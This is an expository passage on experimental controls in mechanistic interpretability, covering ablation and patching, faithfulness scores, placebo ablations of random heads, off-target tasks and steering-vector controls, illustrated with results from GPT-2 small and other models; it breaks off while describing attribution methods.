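# Controls and ablation baselines in interpretability experiments

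## What an interpretability experiment measures and why it needs controls

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In its standard experiment, a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on its behaviour. If a language model can no longer finish a certain kind of sentence when a particular part is disabled, that part was probably involved in finishing such sentences. Researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that the part carries out a specific step of the computation. That claim needs controls, which are extra tests whose results a researcher can predict if the claim and the method are both sound.

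### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it through *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and an *MLP block*, a small feed-forward network that works on the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. An *activation* is any intermediate value that these parts compute.

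Much of the work on controls has used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A *component* is any part that a researcher can change on its own, such as one of those 144 heads, an MLP block, or a single neuron in that block.

### The indirect object task

The running example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

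> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI). It suits this kind of study because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since the ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this score over the probability of "Mary" because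 it cancels out effects common to both names. A head that makes a name likely at the end of the sentence, without favoring either one, raises both logits equally and doesn't change the difference.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. The rest of the model is the circuit's *complement*. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. Its Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, its S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) reduce later attention to "John", and its Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

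Researchers test such a claim by *ablation*, which means overwriting an activation to remove its contribution. The *replacement value* may be zero, an average, or one of several other choices that a later section compares. In *activation patching*, the replacement value comes from a run of the same model on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, as does this report.

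Patching uses two prompts. The *clean* prompt elicits the behaviour, and the *corrupted* prompt is a near-copy altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one, and compares the logit difference with that of an unmodified clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*, and it tests whether the behaviour needs the component. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results when a behaviour needs two heads at once, because noising either head breaks the behaviour but denoising only one does not restore it.

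A patching experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so its results depend a good deal on the corrupted prompt. For the sentence above, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change it to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. Wang and colleagues fill the template with three unrelated names. None of these corruptions would reveal a head that only predicts that a name comes next, because that head does the same thing in both runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

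### Faithfulness and necessity

*Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains after a researcher ablates the complement and leaves only the circuit intact. For IOI the usual formula is the percentage of logit difference recovered:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{logit difference with the complement ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

Wang and colleagues found that their circuit alone fell 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it reached 3.10, or 87%. This score can also go above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more widely than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit omits GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads, which push against the right answer. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

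*Necessity* is the amount of behaviour lost when a researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. A circuit can be faithful without being necessary. Wang and colleagues give the example of a toy model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can solve the task. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, but ablating it causes no loss of behaviour because the other still solves the task.

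When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. A small drop after ablation is therefore poor evidence that the model was not using the component.

### What else can cause a drop

A large drop is also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher ablates five heads and the logit difference halves. The heads may carry out a step in finding the indirect object, but the same result could have less interesting causes.

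The code may have ablated the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing script meant to switch off a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. That output already mixes the outputs of all the block's heads, so the slice doesn't correspond to any single head. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the per-head effects from this script had almost no correlation with those from a corrected version (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

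The replacement value may also cause damage itself. Wang and colleagues point out that later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Replacing the output with zeros removes that offset along with the information the researcher meant to remove. The zeros may also be unlike anything those layers received during training. In either case, the model can fail at the task, and at many others, even if the ablated heads play no special role in the task.

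The score can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a false positive that arises in denoising, where the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that breaks the model and flattens its predictions reduces the wrong answer's lead, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored the right answer. Accuracy can miss the damage an ablation does. GPT-2 small solved none of Huang's addition problems, so no ablation, however destructive, could lower its accuracy on them.

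A drop in performance after an ablation can have several causes, so much of the research on controls is about what else a researcher must show before the drop supports a claim about mechanism. Huang ranks such claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a researcher can read the information off the activations), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. In Huang's own experiment, five heads had a much larger effect than randomly chosen heads, but Huang still classified the finding only as an intervention effect.

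### Three kinds of control

Laboratory sciences have dealt with the same difficulty for much longer. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) explains controls with a hypothetical experiment on whether the caffeine in coffee raises blood pressure. Volunteers drink coffee, and a researcher measures the change in their blood pressure. A rise might come from the caffeine, other compounds in the coffee, the fluid, or something about the measurement.

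A *negative control* is a test that should show no effect if the claim and the method are sound. In a test of whether coffee raises blood pressure, volunteers who sit quietly and drink nothing should show no change. If their blood pressure rises anyway, something other than coffee is raising it. A researcher can also give volunteers coffee and measure something it shouldn't affect, such as flexibility. A change in flexibility would be a warning that the claim or the method may be wrong.

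Decaffeinated coffee is a *placebo*, a negative control that copies the real intervention in everything except the feature thought to matter. It can still raise blood pressure slightly in some people, as drinking any fluid can. Hunter and colleagues therefore distinguish placebos from treatments that should have no effect at all. The researcher isolates the effect of caffeine by comparing blood pressure after regular and decaffeinated coffee.

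A *positive control* is a test on a case with a known effect, which a working method must detect. In an experiment on whether caffeine raises blood pressure, it could be a drug that reliably does. If the instrument shows no rise after the drug, a flat reading after coffee is not evidence that caffeine has no effect.

Each of these has a counterpart in a network. The equivalent of sitting quietly is overwriting an activation with the value it already had, which must leave the output exactly the same. A *placebo intervention* ablates the same number of heads, drawn at random from the same layers, with the same type of replacement value. Like decaffeinated coffee, it may do some harm, so the claim depends on how much more harm ablating the chosen heads does. Instead of testing flexibility, the researcher scores the ablated model on an unrelated task. The researcher can also add a negative control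 that the coffee experiment lacks by applying the method to a *null system*, a network or dataset built to lack the mechanism, and checking whether the method still reports one. For a positive control, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they knew in advance and measured how well each method identified its connections.

| Control | What the researcher does | False conclusion it rules out |
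|---|---|---|
| Placebo intervention | Ablates random heads from the same layers | "These heads matter", when any heads from those layers would do |
| Behaviour that should not change | Scores the same ablation on an unrelated task | "These heads serve this task", when the ablation harms the model generally |
| Null system | Applies the method where no mechanism exists | "The method found a mechanism", when it returns one from anything |
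| Positive control | Applies the method to a known circuit | "There is no mechanism here", when the method could not have found it |

When a control fails, the effect can still be real even though its explanation is wrong. *The controls that got out of control* (Schneider, 2025) describes a 1995 experiment in which Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues injected nematode worms with antisense RNA, a strand meant to silence a gene by binding to its messenger RNA. About half of the treated animals showed the expected defect, but so did animals given the sense strand, a negative control that should not have bound to anything. The silencing was real, but the accepted explanation was wrong. Later work traced the silencing to double-stranded RNA, which contaminates such preparations in small amounts. Schneider adds that a failed control more often means a flaw in the set-up.

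### Three meanings of "baseline"

"Baseline" is a confusing word in this literature because researchers use it for three different things. One is what replaces the removed activation, as in "ablation baseline", which is called the *replacement value* from here on. Hanna and colleagues use "baseline" in a closely related way, for the input that supplies the replacement activations.

"Baseline" can also mean the result that counts as nothing when a researcher computes a score, and for that the term will be *zero point*. In the formula above, the zero point is a logit difference of zero, where the model has no preference between the names. Mueller and colleagues instead subtract the score of a model with every component ablated:

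$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

where *m* is the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues, and Zhang and Nanda, subtract the score of the corrupted run. The choice alters the number even when the circuit's output stays the same. Take the IOI circuit's logit difference of 3.10 against 3.56. If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 1.0 (an invented figure), the score would be 82% instead of 87%. If the corrupted run swapped the names and exactly reversed the preference, to −3.56, it would be 94%.

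The meaning of a negative score also depends on the zero point. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses the fully ablated model as zero, so a negative score means that the circuit did worse than that model, regardless of which answer the circuit ranked higher. Of 59 circuits that the study built with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching, and tested on the kind of data they came from, four scored zero or less.

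Finally, "baseline" can mean whatever a researcher compares the result against, such as a set of random heads or a rival circuit. This report calls that a *comparison group*. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacked the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's was off by 0.46, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The simpler circuit's gaps appeared only when they removed further heads from both it and the full model, and the model kept much more of its performance. When they searched more aggressively for damaging removals, they found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

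## Placebo interventions: matched random components and directions

Before crediting five attention heads with a role in a task, a researcher needs to know how much ablating any five heads would hurt performance. A placebo intervention measures this by repeating the ablation on other heads. The result depends a good deal on which heads the researcher picks and how many sets they test.

### Building a placebo ablation

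Suppose we claim that three heads in GPT-2 small, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, copy the name in the IOI task. Testing this takes five steps.

1. Fix the candidate set. If the researcher chose these heads because ablating them hurt the most, the final measurement has to use prompts that played no part in the choice.
2. Decide what to match. Number and component type are the minimum, so three heads need three other heads for comparison, not three neurons. Layer usually comes next, because damage to an early layer passes through all the later ones. If the heads supposedly work by attending to something, the researcher can also match their *attention mass*, the share of their attention that goes to it.
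3. Remove the candidates from the pool. Here that leaves ten heads in layer 9 and eleven in layer 10.
4. Draw many random sets from the pool and ablate each one, with the same replacement value, prompts and score.
5. Rank the candidate set's effect among the effects of the random sets.

In this example there are only 495 possible placebo sets (45 pairs in layer 9 times 11 heads in layer 10), so a researcher could try them all. With more candidates the number soon becomes too large, and the researcher samples instead and computes a *Monte Carlo p-value*:

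$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

*B* is the number of random sets, and *k* is the number of those sets whose effect is at least as large as the candidate set's. Suppose ablating the three heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and one of 19 random sets lowers it by at least as much. Then *p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1) = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. If the three heads were no different from those in the random sets, their effect would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and would come first or second 10% of the time.

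The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the candidate set as one more draw. If the candidate set beats all 19 random sets, the p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 draws. Without the added ones, it would be zero, which 19 draws can't justify. With 1,000 draws, the lowest possible value is about 0.001.

Step 1 matters because selection alone can produce a tiny p-value. There are about 481 million ways to choose five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If a researcher ablates each head separately and takes the five with the largest effects, no other five can have a higher average individual effect on the same prompts. The p-value will then be close to its minimum even if all the differences between heads are noise. Fresh prompts remove that advantage, but the candidates still benefit from having been chosen by a search, unlike the random sets. A stricter null,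 covered in a later section, repeats the whole search where there is nothing to find.

### Huang's test of five heads

Huang followed this procedure for a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt lists four common words followed by a full stop, then repeats the first three. The model should supply the fourth.

The ablation had to be fixed first because the faulty script described earlier did not isolate single heads. Huang's corrected version zeroes the head's slice of the input to the *output projection*, the matrix that combines the 12 heads' outputs. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the effects from the faulty and corrected versions were again uncorrelated (r = 0.001), and their top five heads did not overlap.

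A placebo can't expose a bug like this one, because the random heads go through the same faulty code. Huang wrote separate tests to check that the ablation zeroes the requested slice, leaves the other slices unchanged, and stops affecting the output once removed.

Huang scored both tasks by the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, measured in nats. Accuracy was a poor score because it could not fall on the addition problems, which Huang used as an unrelated task. GPT-2 small also got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and the probability of the right word could drop a lot while that word still ranked first. The average log-probability was −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition, so both scores could still fall.

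Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves. On the discovery half, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn and picked the five whose loss lowered the log-probability most. Three were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. The other half, which Huang had held out, gave almost the same ranking of heads (a rank correlation of 0.974, where 1 means identical order). Huang then compared the five heads with 1,000 random draws of each of two kinds:

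| Heads ablated | Mean drop on held-out prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers, candidates excluded | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies the right word's probability by about 0.66. No random draw of either kind produced a drop that large, so *p* = 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 for both comparisons. The mean drop is somewhat higher for the layer-matched draws than for draws from the whole model, as expected if heads in the chosen layers matter more than average.

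This is good evidence that the effect is real and larger than that of neighbouring heads, but Huang's figures are averages over heads ablated one at a time. The thousand random draws reuse the 144 effects Huang had already measured, so they took almost no extra compute, but nobody ablated the five heads together. A joint ablation could give quite different results, as the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit showed. The random heads were also zeroed, so the placebo includes some of the harm that zeroing does in general. But zeroing a head with an unusually large average output probably does more harm than zeroing its neighbours, and Huang did not match heads on average output.

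Huang also tested whether the five heads matter more for copying than for addition by subtracting the drop on addition from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the drop on addition was about 0.27 nats. Random sets had a mean difference of 0.011 nats, but they varied widely, and 77 of the 1,000 had a difference at least as large as that of the five heads (*p* = 0.078).

More data could have strengthened or weakened that result, so Huang ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and *p* rose to 0.274. The effect on copying itself still exceeded both sets of controls (*p* = 0.001). So the five heads matter far more for copying than other heads do, but there is little reason to think they serve copying in particular. The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, whose own top five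 heads had a difference of 0.492 nats against a random mean of 0.023 (*p* = 0.001).

### How one random draw can mislead

A single random draw is sometimes enough for a control, which helps when each draw requires another run of a large model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with inserted codewords that the model had to recall later in the text. Zeroing four heads in the first layer cut its accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while zeroing four other heads in that layer left accuracy at 84.7%. Xu also zeroed all 16 heads in the layer to get an upper bound on the damage. Accuracy fell to 12.9%, so losing the original four heads accounted for nearly all of that damage.

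Xu's results for Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, were much less clear. Here the test sequences contained a pair of random tokens, A and B, and ended with a second A. The score was the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction was B. The unmodified model scored 4.05%. Ablating the 11 heads that attended most selectively to B's position lowered the score to zero. But ablating a matched random placebo set, with the same number of heads in each layer, raised it to 36.05%, about nine times the unmodified model's score.

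Xu then repeated the random ablation with eight more seeds. Mean accuracy after ablation was 8.02%, with single draws ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. The lowest draw removed 84% of the model's accuracy, so a researcher who saw only that draw would conclude that random heads in these layers matter almost as much as the chosen ones. Xu looked for particular heads behind the rise at the first seed but found no consistent mechanism, and attributed most of the rise to which heads happened to be drawn. Results varied much less in OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, which scored 1.00% without ablation, 0.90% with the original draw, and between 0.75% and 1.95% with the eight new ones.

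Xu recommends at least five draws when the placebo's effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a small effect can also come from a wide distribution. If the first seed for Pythia 1B had given 4%, Xu would have had no reason under this rule to draw again and would have missed the spread.

Averaging over a few random draws doesn't always help either. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which six of the 24 layers use ordinary attention and the other 18 use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute. Removing the six ordinary attention layers raised the model's *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five draws, about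 66 times as high as removing the ordinary attention layers did.

One draw, which included layer 0 and had a perplexity of 204,370, caused nearly all of that gap. The other four draws averaged 350, which is better than the 625 for the attention layers. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so the targeted ablation could not have included it, whereas a random choice of six layers includes it a quarter of the time. Borobia and colleagues advise caution about this average for the same reason. The median would have been a safer summary, and drawing layers at depths similar to those of the attention layers would have made a fairer placebo.

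### How the matching rule affects the verdict

Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compare matching rules more systematically in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, a study of Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. Researchers look for "visual heads" in such models by ranking attention heads by how much they attend to the part of the image that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag produced 12 rankings by varying the question's wording, the token positions where they read attention, and the images. They took the top 100 heads from each ranking, about 9% of the model's heads.

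Each set of heads went through two tests. The *masking* test stops the heads from attending to the image. Its score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus any drop on an image that does not contain the answer. The *steering* test shows the model a grid of four pictures and forces the heads to attend to one of them. Its score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus the probability when they attend to a wrong one.

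Each set of 100 had two groups of 20 placebo sets. In the first group, the random heads matched the originals in layer. In the second, each random head also came from the same fifth as the original when heads were ranked by general attention to images. The table shows how many of the 12 discovered sets beat all 20 of their placebos.

| Test | Matched on layer | Matched on layer and attention mass |
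|---|---|---|
| Masking | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Steering | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The masking results hardly depend on the matching rule, but the steering results do. For one of the sets, the p-value for steering fell from 0.33 to 0.048 when the placebos also matched on attention mass, although the set and its score had not changed. The more closely matched placebos were easier to beat, though one might expect the opposite. The placebos' steering scores varied widely under both rules, so 20 draws give only a rough estimate of their normal range.

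Twenty placebo draws per test are too few to show significance across 12 tests. The lowest possible p-value with 20 draws is 1/21, or 0.048. The Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest of the 12 p-values by 12, which gives 0.57. About 0.6 of the 12 sets would be expected to beat all their placebos by chance. Four did, but many of the sets share heads, so the tests aren't independent.

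For masking, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched placebos for the two sets with the strongest effects. These sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while their placebos averaged almost exactly zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. Both sets scored higher than all 250 placebos, and their corrected p-value was 0.048.

Other comparison sets were meant to be harder to beat than random heads. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to images in general gave a score of −0.002, so heavy attention to images does not explain the result. Masking 400 random heads, four times as many as in the discovered sets, gave only 0.025.

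Each added matching requirement shrinks the pool of possible placebos, which limits how closely they can be matched. In Kadir and Sonntag's experiment, the discovered heads carried three to six times as much image attention as any layer-matched placebo set. After excluding the discovered heads, the researchers sometimes had too few similar heads left in the same layer, and in those cases they took heads from the nearest available fifth.

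The heads that remain may also do the same job as the candidates. Xu found a possible case in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Ablating four chosen heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but ablating four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%, nearly three-quarters as large a drop. Xu suggests that these layers contain many heads involved in the same behaviour. If so, the random ablation removed some of these heads too, and the comparison understates how much the behaviour depends on them. But Xu drew only one random set, so the result may also be due to chance.

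### Placebos for steering

Steering needs a placebo as much as ablation does, because almost any strong intervention can change a model's answer. In Kadir and Sonntag's main experiment, the 12 discovered sets had steering scores between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Yet Gandikota and Bau's *Gaze Heads* (2026), one of the two sources of Kadir and Sonntag's ranking methods, had compared its steering result with a single random set.

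Kadir and Sonntag compared against only one random set in some of their own follow-up tests. On 11 tasks that involve pointing at part of an image, a discovered set of 20 heads scored 0.139 and one layer-matched random set scored 0.102, or 73% as much. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.025 to 0.049, excludes zero, but it reflects variation between the 880 test items and not between random sets. It shows that the discovered heads steer better than those 20 random heads. Another random set might have scored higher or lower.

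The strength of the intervention also matters. The main experiment added 10,000 to the heads' raw attention scores for the chosen picture and subtracted 10,000 for the rest of the image. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so practically all of a head's attention goes to the chosen picture, whatever the head normally does. In a pilot with a strength of 3, one discovered set scored 0.869 while its five placebos scored between −0.279 and 0.029. At a strength of 10,000, the same set did no better than its placebos. This is only weak evidence that a very strong intervention can hide a difference that a weaker one would show, because five placebo draws can't give a p-value below 1/6.

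Another form of steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets its strength. Researchers often compute *v* as the mean activation on prompts that express some concept, such as politeness, minus the mean on prompts that don't. The simplest placebo is a random vector of the same length, used to test whether any change of that size to the activation would make the model more polite.

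That turns out to be a rather weak comparison. An *isotropic* random vector, one equally likely to point in any direction, is almost at right angles to any given direction when there are many dimensions. If *u* is such a vector with length 1, *w* is any fixed direction with length 1, and *d* is the number of dimensions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot w)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the typical overlap between a random direction and a fixed one is 1/√768, or about 0.036. Suppose the later layers respond to some direction *w*, and the steering vector has a hypothetical overlap of 0.5 with it. The steering vector then pushes along *w* about 14 times as hard as a typical random vector of equal length. Any other vector with the same length and overlap would push just as hard, even if it had nothing to do with politeness.

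Activations also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. If 20 of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variation, an isotropic random vector would have, on average, only 2.6% of its squared length in those 20. A vector computed from real activations would probably have far more. If the later layers respond mainly to the directions in which activations vary most, the random vector may have little effect simply because it lies mostly outside them.

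Shuffling the labels gives a better match. The researcher randomly reassigns the prompts to the "polite" and "not polite" groups, recomputes the difference in means, and rescales it to the length of *v*. Before rescaling, the covariance of these shuffled vectors over many shuffles is

$$\Sigma\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

where Σ is the covariance of the activations across all the prompts and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. So the shuffled vectors favour the same directions as the activations do. Some of that variation comes from politeness itself, which means that a shuffled vector can carry a little of the real one, with either sign.

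Shuffled vectors still don't correspond to any particular concept. To test whether the content of the vector matters, the researcher can compute one in the same way for an unrelated concept, such as whether a prompt is about sport, scale it to the same length, and measure its effect on politeness. If it increases politeness nearly as much, the original vector's effect probably has little to do with politeness as a concept. A vector for a related concept, such as formality, is a poor control because it might make text more polite through that relationship. Several unrelated concepts are better than one, for the same reason that several random sets of heads are.

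### Placebic explanations

The same idea applies when the treatment is an explanation and the outcome is what its reader does. A *placebic* explanation looks like a real one but contains no information relevant to the case. The word comes from a 1978 psychology paper by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on reasons that give no real justification.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, a language model wrote a short explanation of the forecast based on SHAP values, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered it. A judge then guessed which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. All the judges saw the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general error statistics. Some also saw the explanation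 for that week, and others saw one written for a different week.

| Explanation shown | Judgments | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | .450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 240 | .479 | 3.95 |
| Placebo, from another week | 240 | .458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (*p* = .71). Real explanations raised confidence compared with no explanation (*p* = .002), while the effect of placebo explanations fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because there was a text to read, regardless of what it said.

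The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Confidence did not differ significantly between real and placebo explanations (*p* = .12), but that isn't evidence that the two work equally well. The 95% credible interval for the real explanations' effect on accuracy ran from cutting the odds of a correct answer by about a third to more than doubling them, so a useful benefit remains possible. The real explanations also had little to add here, since they mostly restated in prose the SHAP values that every judge could already see.

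The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two language models that had written the explanations. Lukassen and colleagues used them in place of non-expert readers and note that the results still need checking with people.

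## Behaviours that should not change: testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

Ablating a circuit may harm a task more than ablating random components does, even if the circuit is not specific to that task, because the same would be true of a component that every task needs. Layer 0 of Qwen3.5-0.8B is probably such a component, since ablating the only random draw that included it damaged general text prediction far more than ablating the others did. A researcher studying IOI would probably see performance collapse when they ablated layer 0 and fall much less when they ablated other layers, and might then conclude that layer 0's role is to find indirect objects.

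To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, the researcher also measures the ablation's effect on an *off-target task*, which the claimed mechanism should not affect. Ablating Huang's five copying heads had a larger effect than ablating any of the random sets, but it did not reliably affect copying more than addition.

### Choosing an off-target task

An off-target task is a useful control only if the model can do it. On Huang's addition problems, GPT-2 small typically gave the right sum a probability of only about 0.06% before any ablation. An ablation can't remove an ability the model lacks, so a small drop on those problems is poor evidence that the heads play no part in arithmetic.

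The score before ablation also needs to be well above chance, so that it has room to fall. A model that gets 57% of true-or-false questions right can lose only about seven points before it is guessing, however much damage the ablation does.

Loss on ordinary text usually meets both conditions. In Xu's small story model, zeroing the four heads that codeword recall depended on raised this loss only from 1.706 to 1.823. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer raised it almost as much, to 1.802, but did not reduce recall. Zeroing all 16 heads raised it to 3.963, so this loss is sensitive to general damage. The four heads therefore seem to matter specifically for recall.

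Average loss can hide damage to one narrow ability, so some researchers test several tasks separately. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads behind abilities such as mathematics and programming in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They zeroed many random sets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted a linear regression that gives most heads a weight of zero. Zeroing the five heads that the regression linked to the largest drops in accuracy cut performance on the target ability by up to 60%, while scores on general benchmarks changed little. They also found "universal heads", whose removal damages many abilities at once. A comparison with random heads would not have distinguished these from the task-specific heads.

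An off-target task rules out more alternative explanations when it resembles the target task. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave models an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked them either to calculate it or to spell it out in words. Both tasks require the model to read digits and symbols, but only calculation requires arithmetic. If an ablation hurts calculation but not spelling out, the circuit does more than read the expression. An unrelated task, such as choosing a pronoun, could not show this because it doesn't require reading an expression at all.

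### Swapping the circuit instead of the task

Drops are hard to compare across tasks because losing ten points on an easy task may not represent the same amount of damage as losing ten on a hard one. Li and Subramani (2026) avoid this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by holding the task fixed and changing the circuit. They find a circuit for each of several tasks, then compare how much performance on a task drops when they remove its own circuit and when they remove the other tasks' circuits.

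Let Acc<sub>T</sub>(*S*) be the accuracy on task *T* after ablating the set of components *S*, with Acc<sub>T</sub>(∅) for the intact model. *C*<sub>T</sub> is the circuit for task *T*, and *R*<sub>T</sub> is a random set of the same size. Necessity is then

$$\nu_T = \frac{\text{Acc}_T(R_T) - \text{Acc}_T(C_T)}{\text{Acc}_T(\varnothing)}$$

This is stricter than the definition of necessity given earlier, because it counts only the damage beyond what the random set causes. The *specificity gap* compares the drop from the task's own circuit with the average drop from the circuits of the other tasks, of which there are *n*:

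$$\sigma_T = \big[\text{Acc}_T(\varnothing) - \text{Acc}_T(C_T)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{U \neq T}\big[\text{Acc}_T(\varnothing) - \text{Acc}_T(C_U)\big]$$

The intact model's accuracy cancels out, so the gap is the average accuracy with other tasks' circuits removed minus the accuracy with the task's own circuit removed. A gap near zero means that removing the other circuits lowers accuracy about as much, on average, as removing the task's own.

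An invented example with two tasks shows how a circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| Components ablated | Accuracy on IOI | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| IOI circuit | 20% | 18% |
| Addition circuit | 22% | 15% |
| Random set of equal size | 85% | 80% |

The IOI circuit has a necessity of (85 − 20)/95 = 0.68, which looks like strong evidence that it matters for IOI, but its specificity gap is only 22 − 20 = 2 points. Someone who compared it with the random set only on the IOI column would miss that ablating the circuit also ruins addition.

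### How specific are circuits in practice?

Li and Subramani ran this comparison on five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task on recalling an object's colour from a passage, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

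They found circuits with two *attribution* methods, which estimate the effect of patching every component without patching each one separately. The estimate starts from edge attribution patching:

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here *a*<sub>c</sub> is the activation of component *c*, *x* and *x′* are the clean and corrupted prompts, and *L* is the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient is the rate at which *L* changes with the activation, so multiplying it by the actual change in activation gives a rough estimate of the patching effect. This fails if the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, therefore averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but computes the gradient with modified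 rules meant to approximate real patching more closely.

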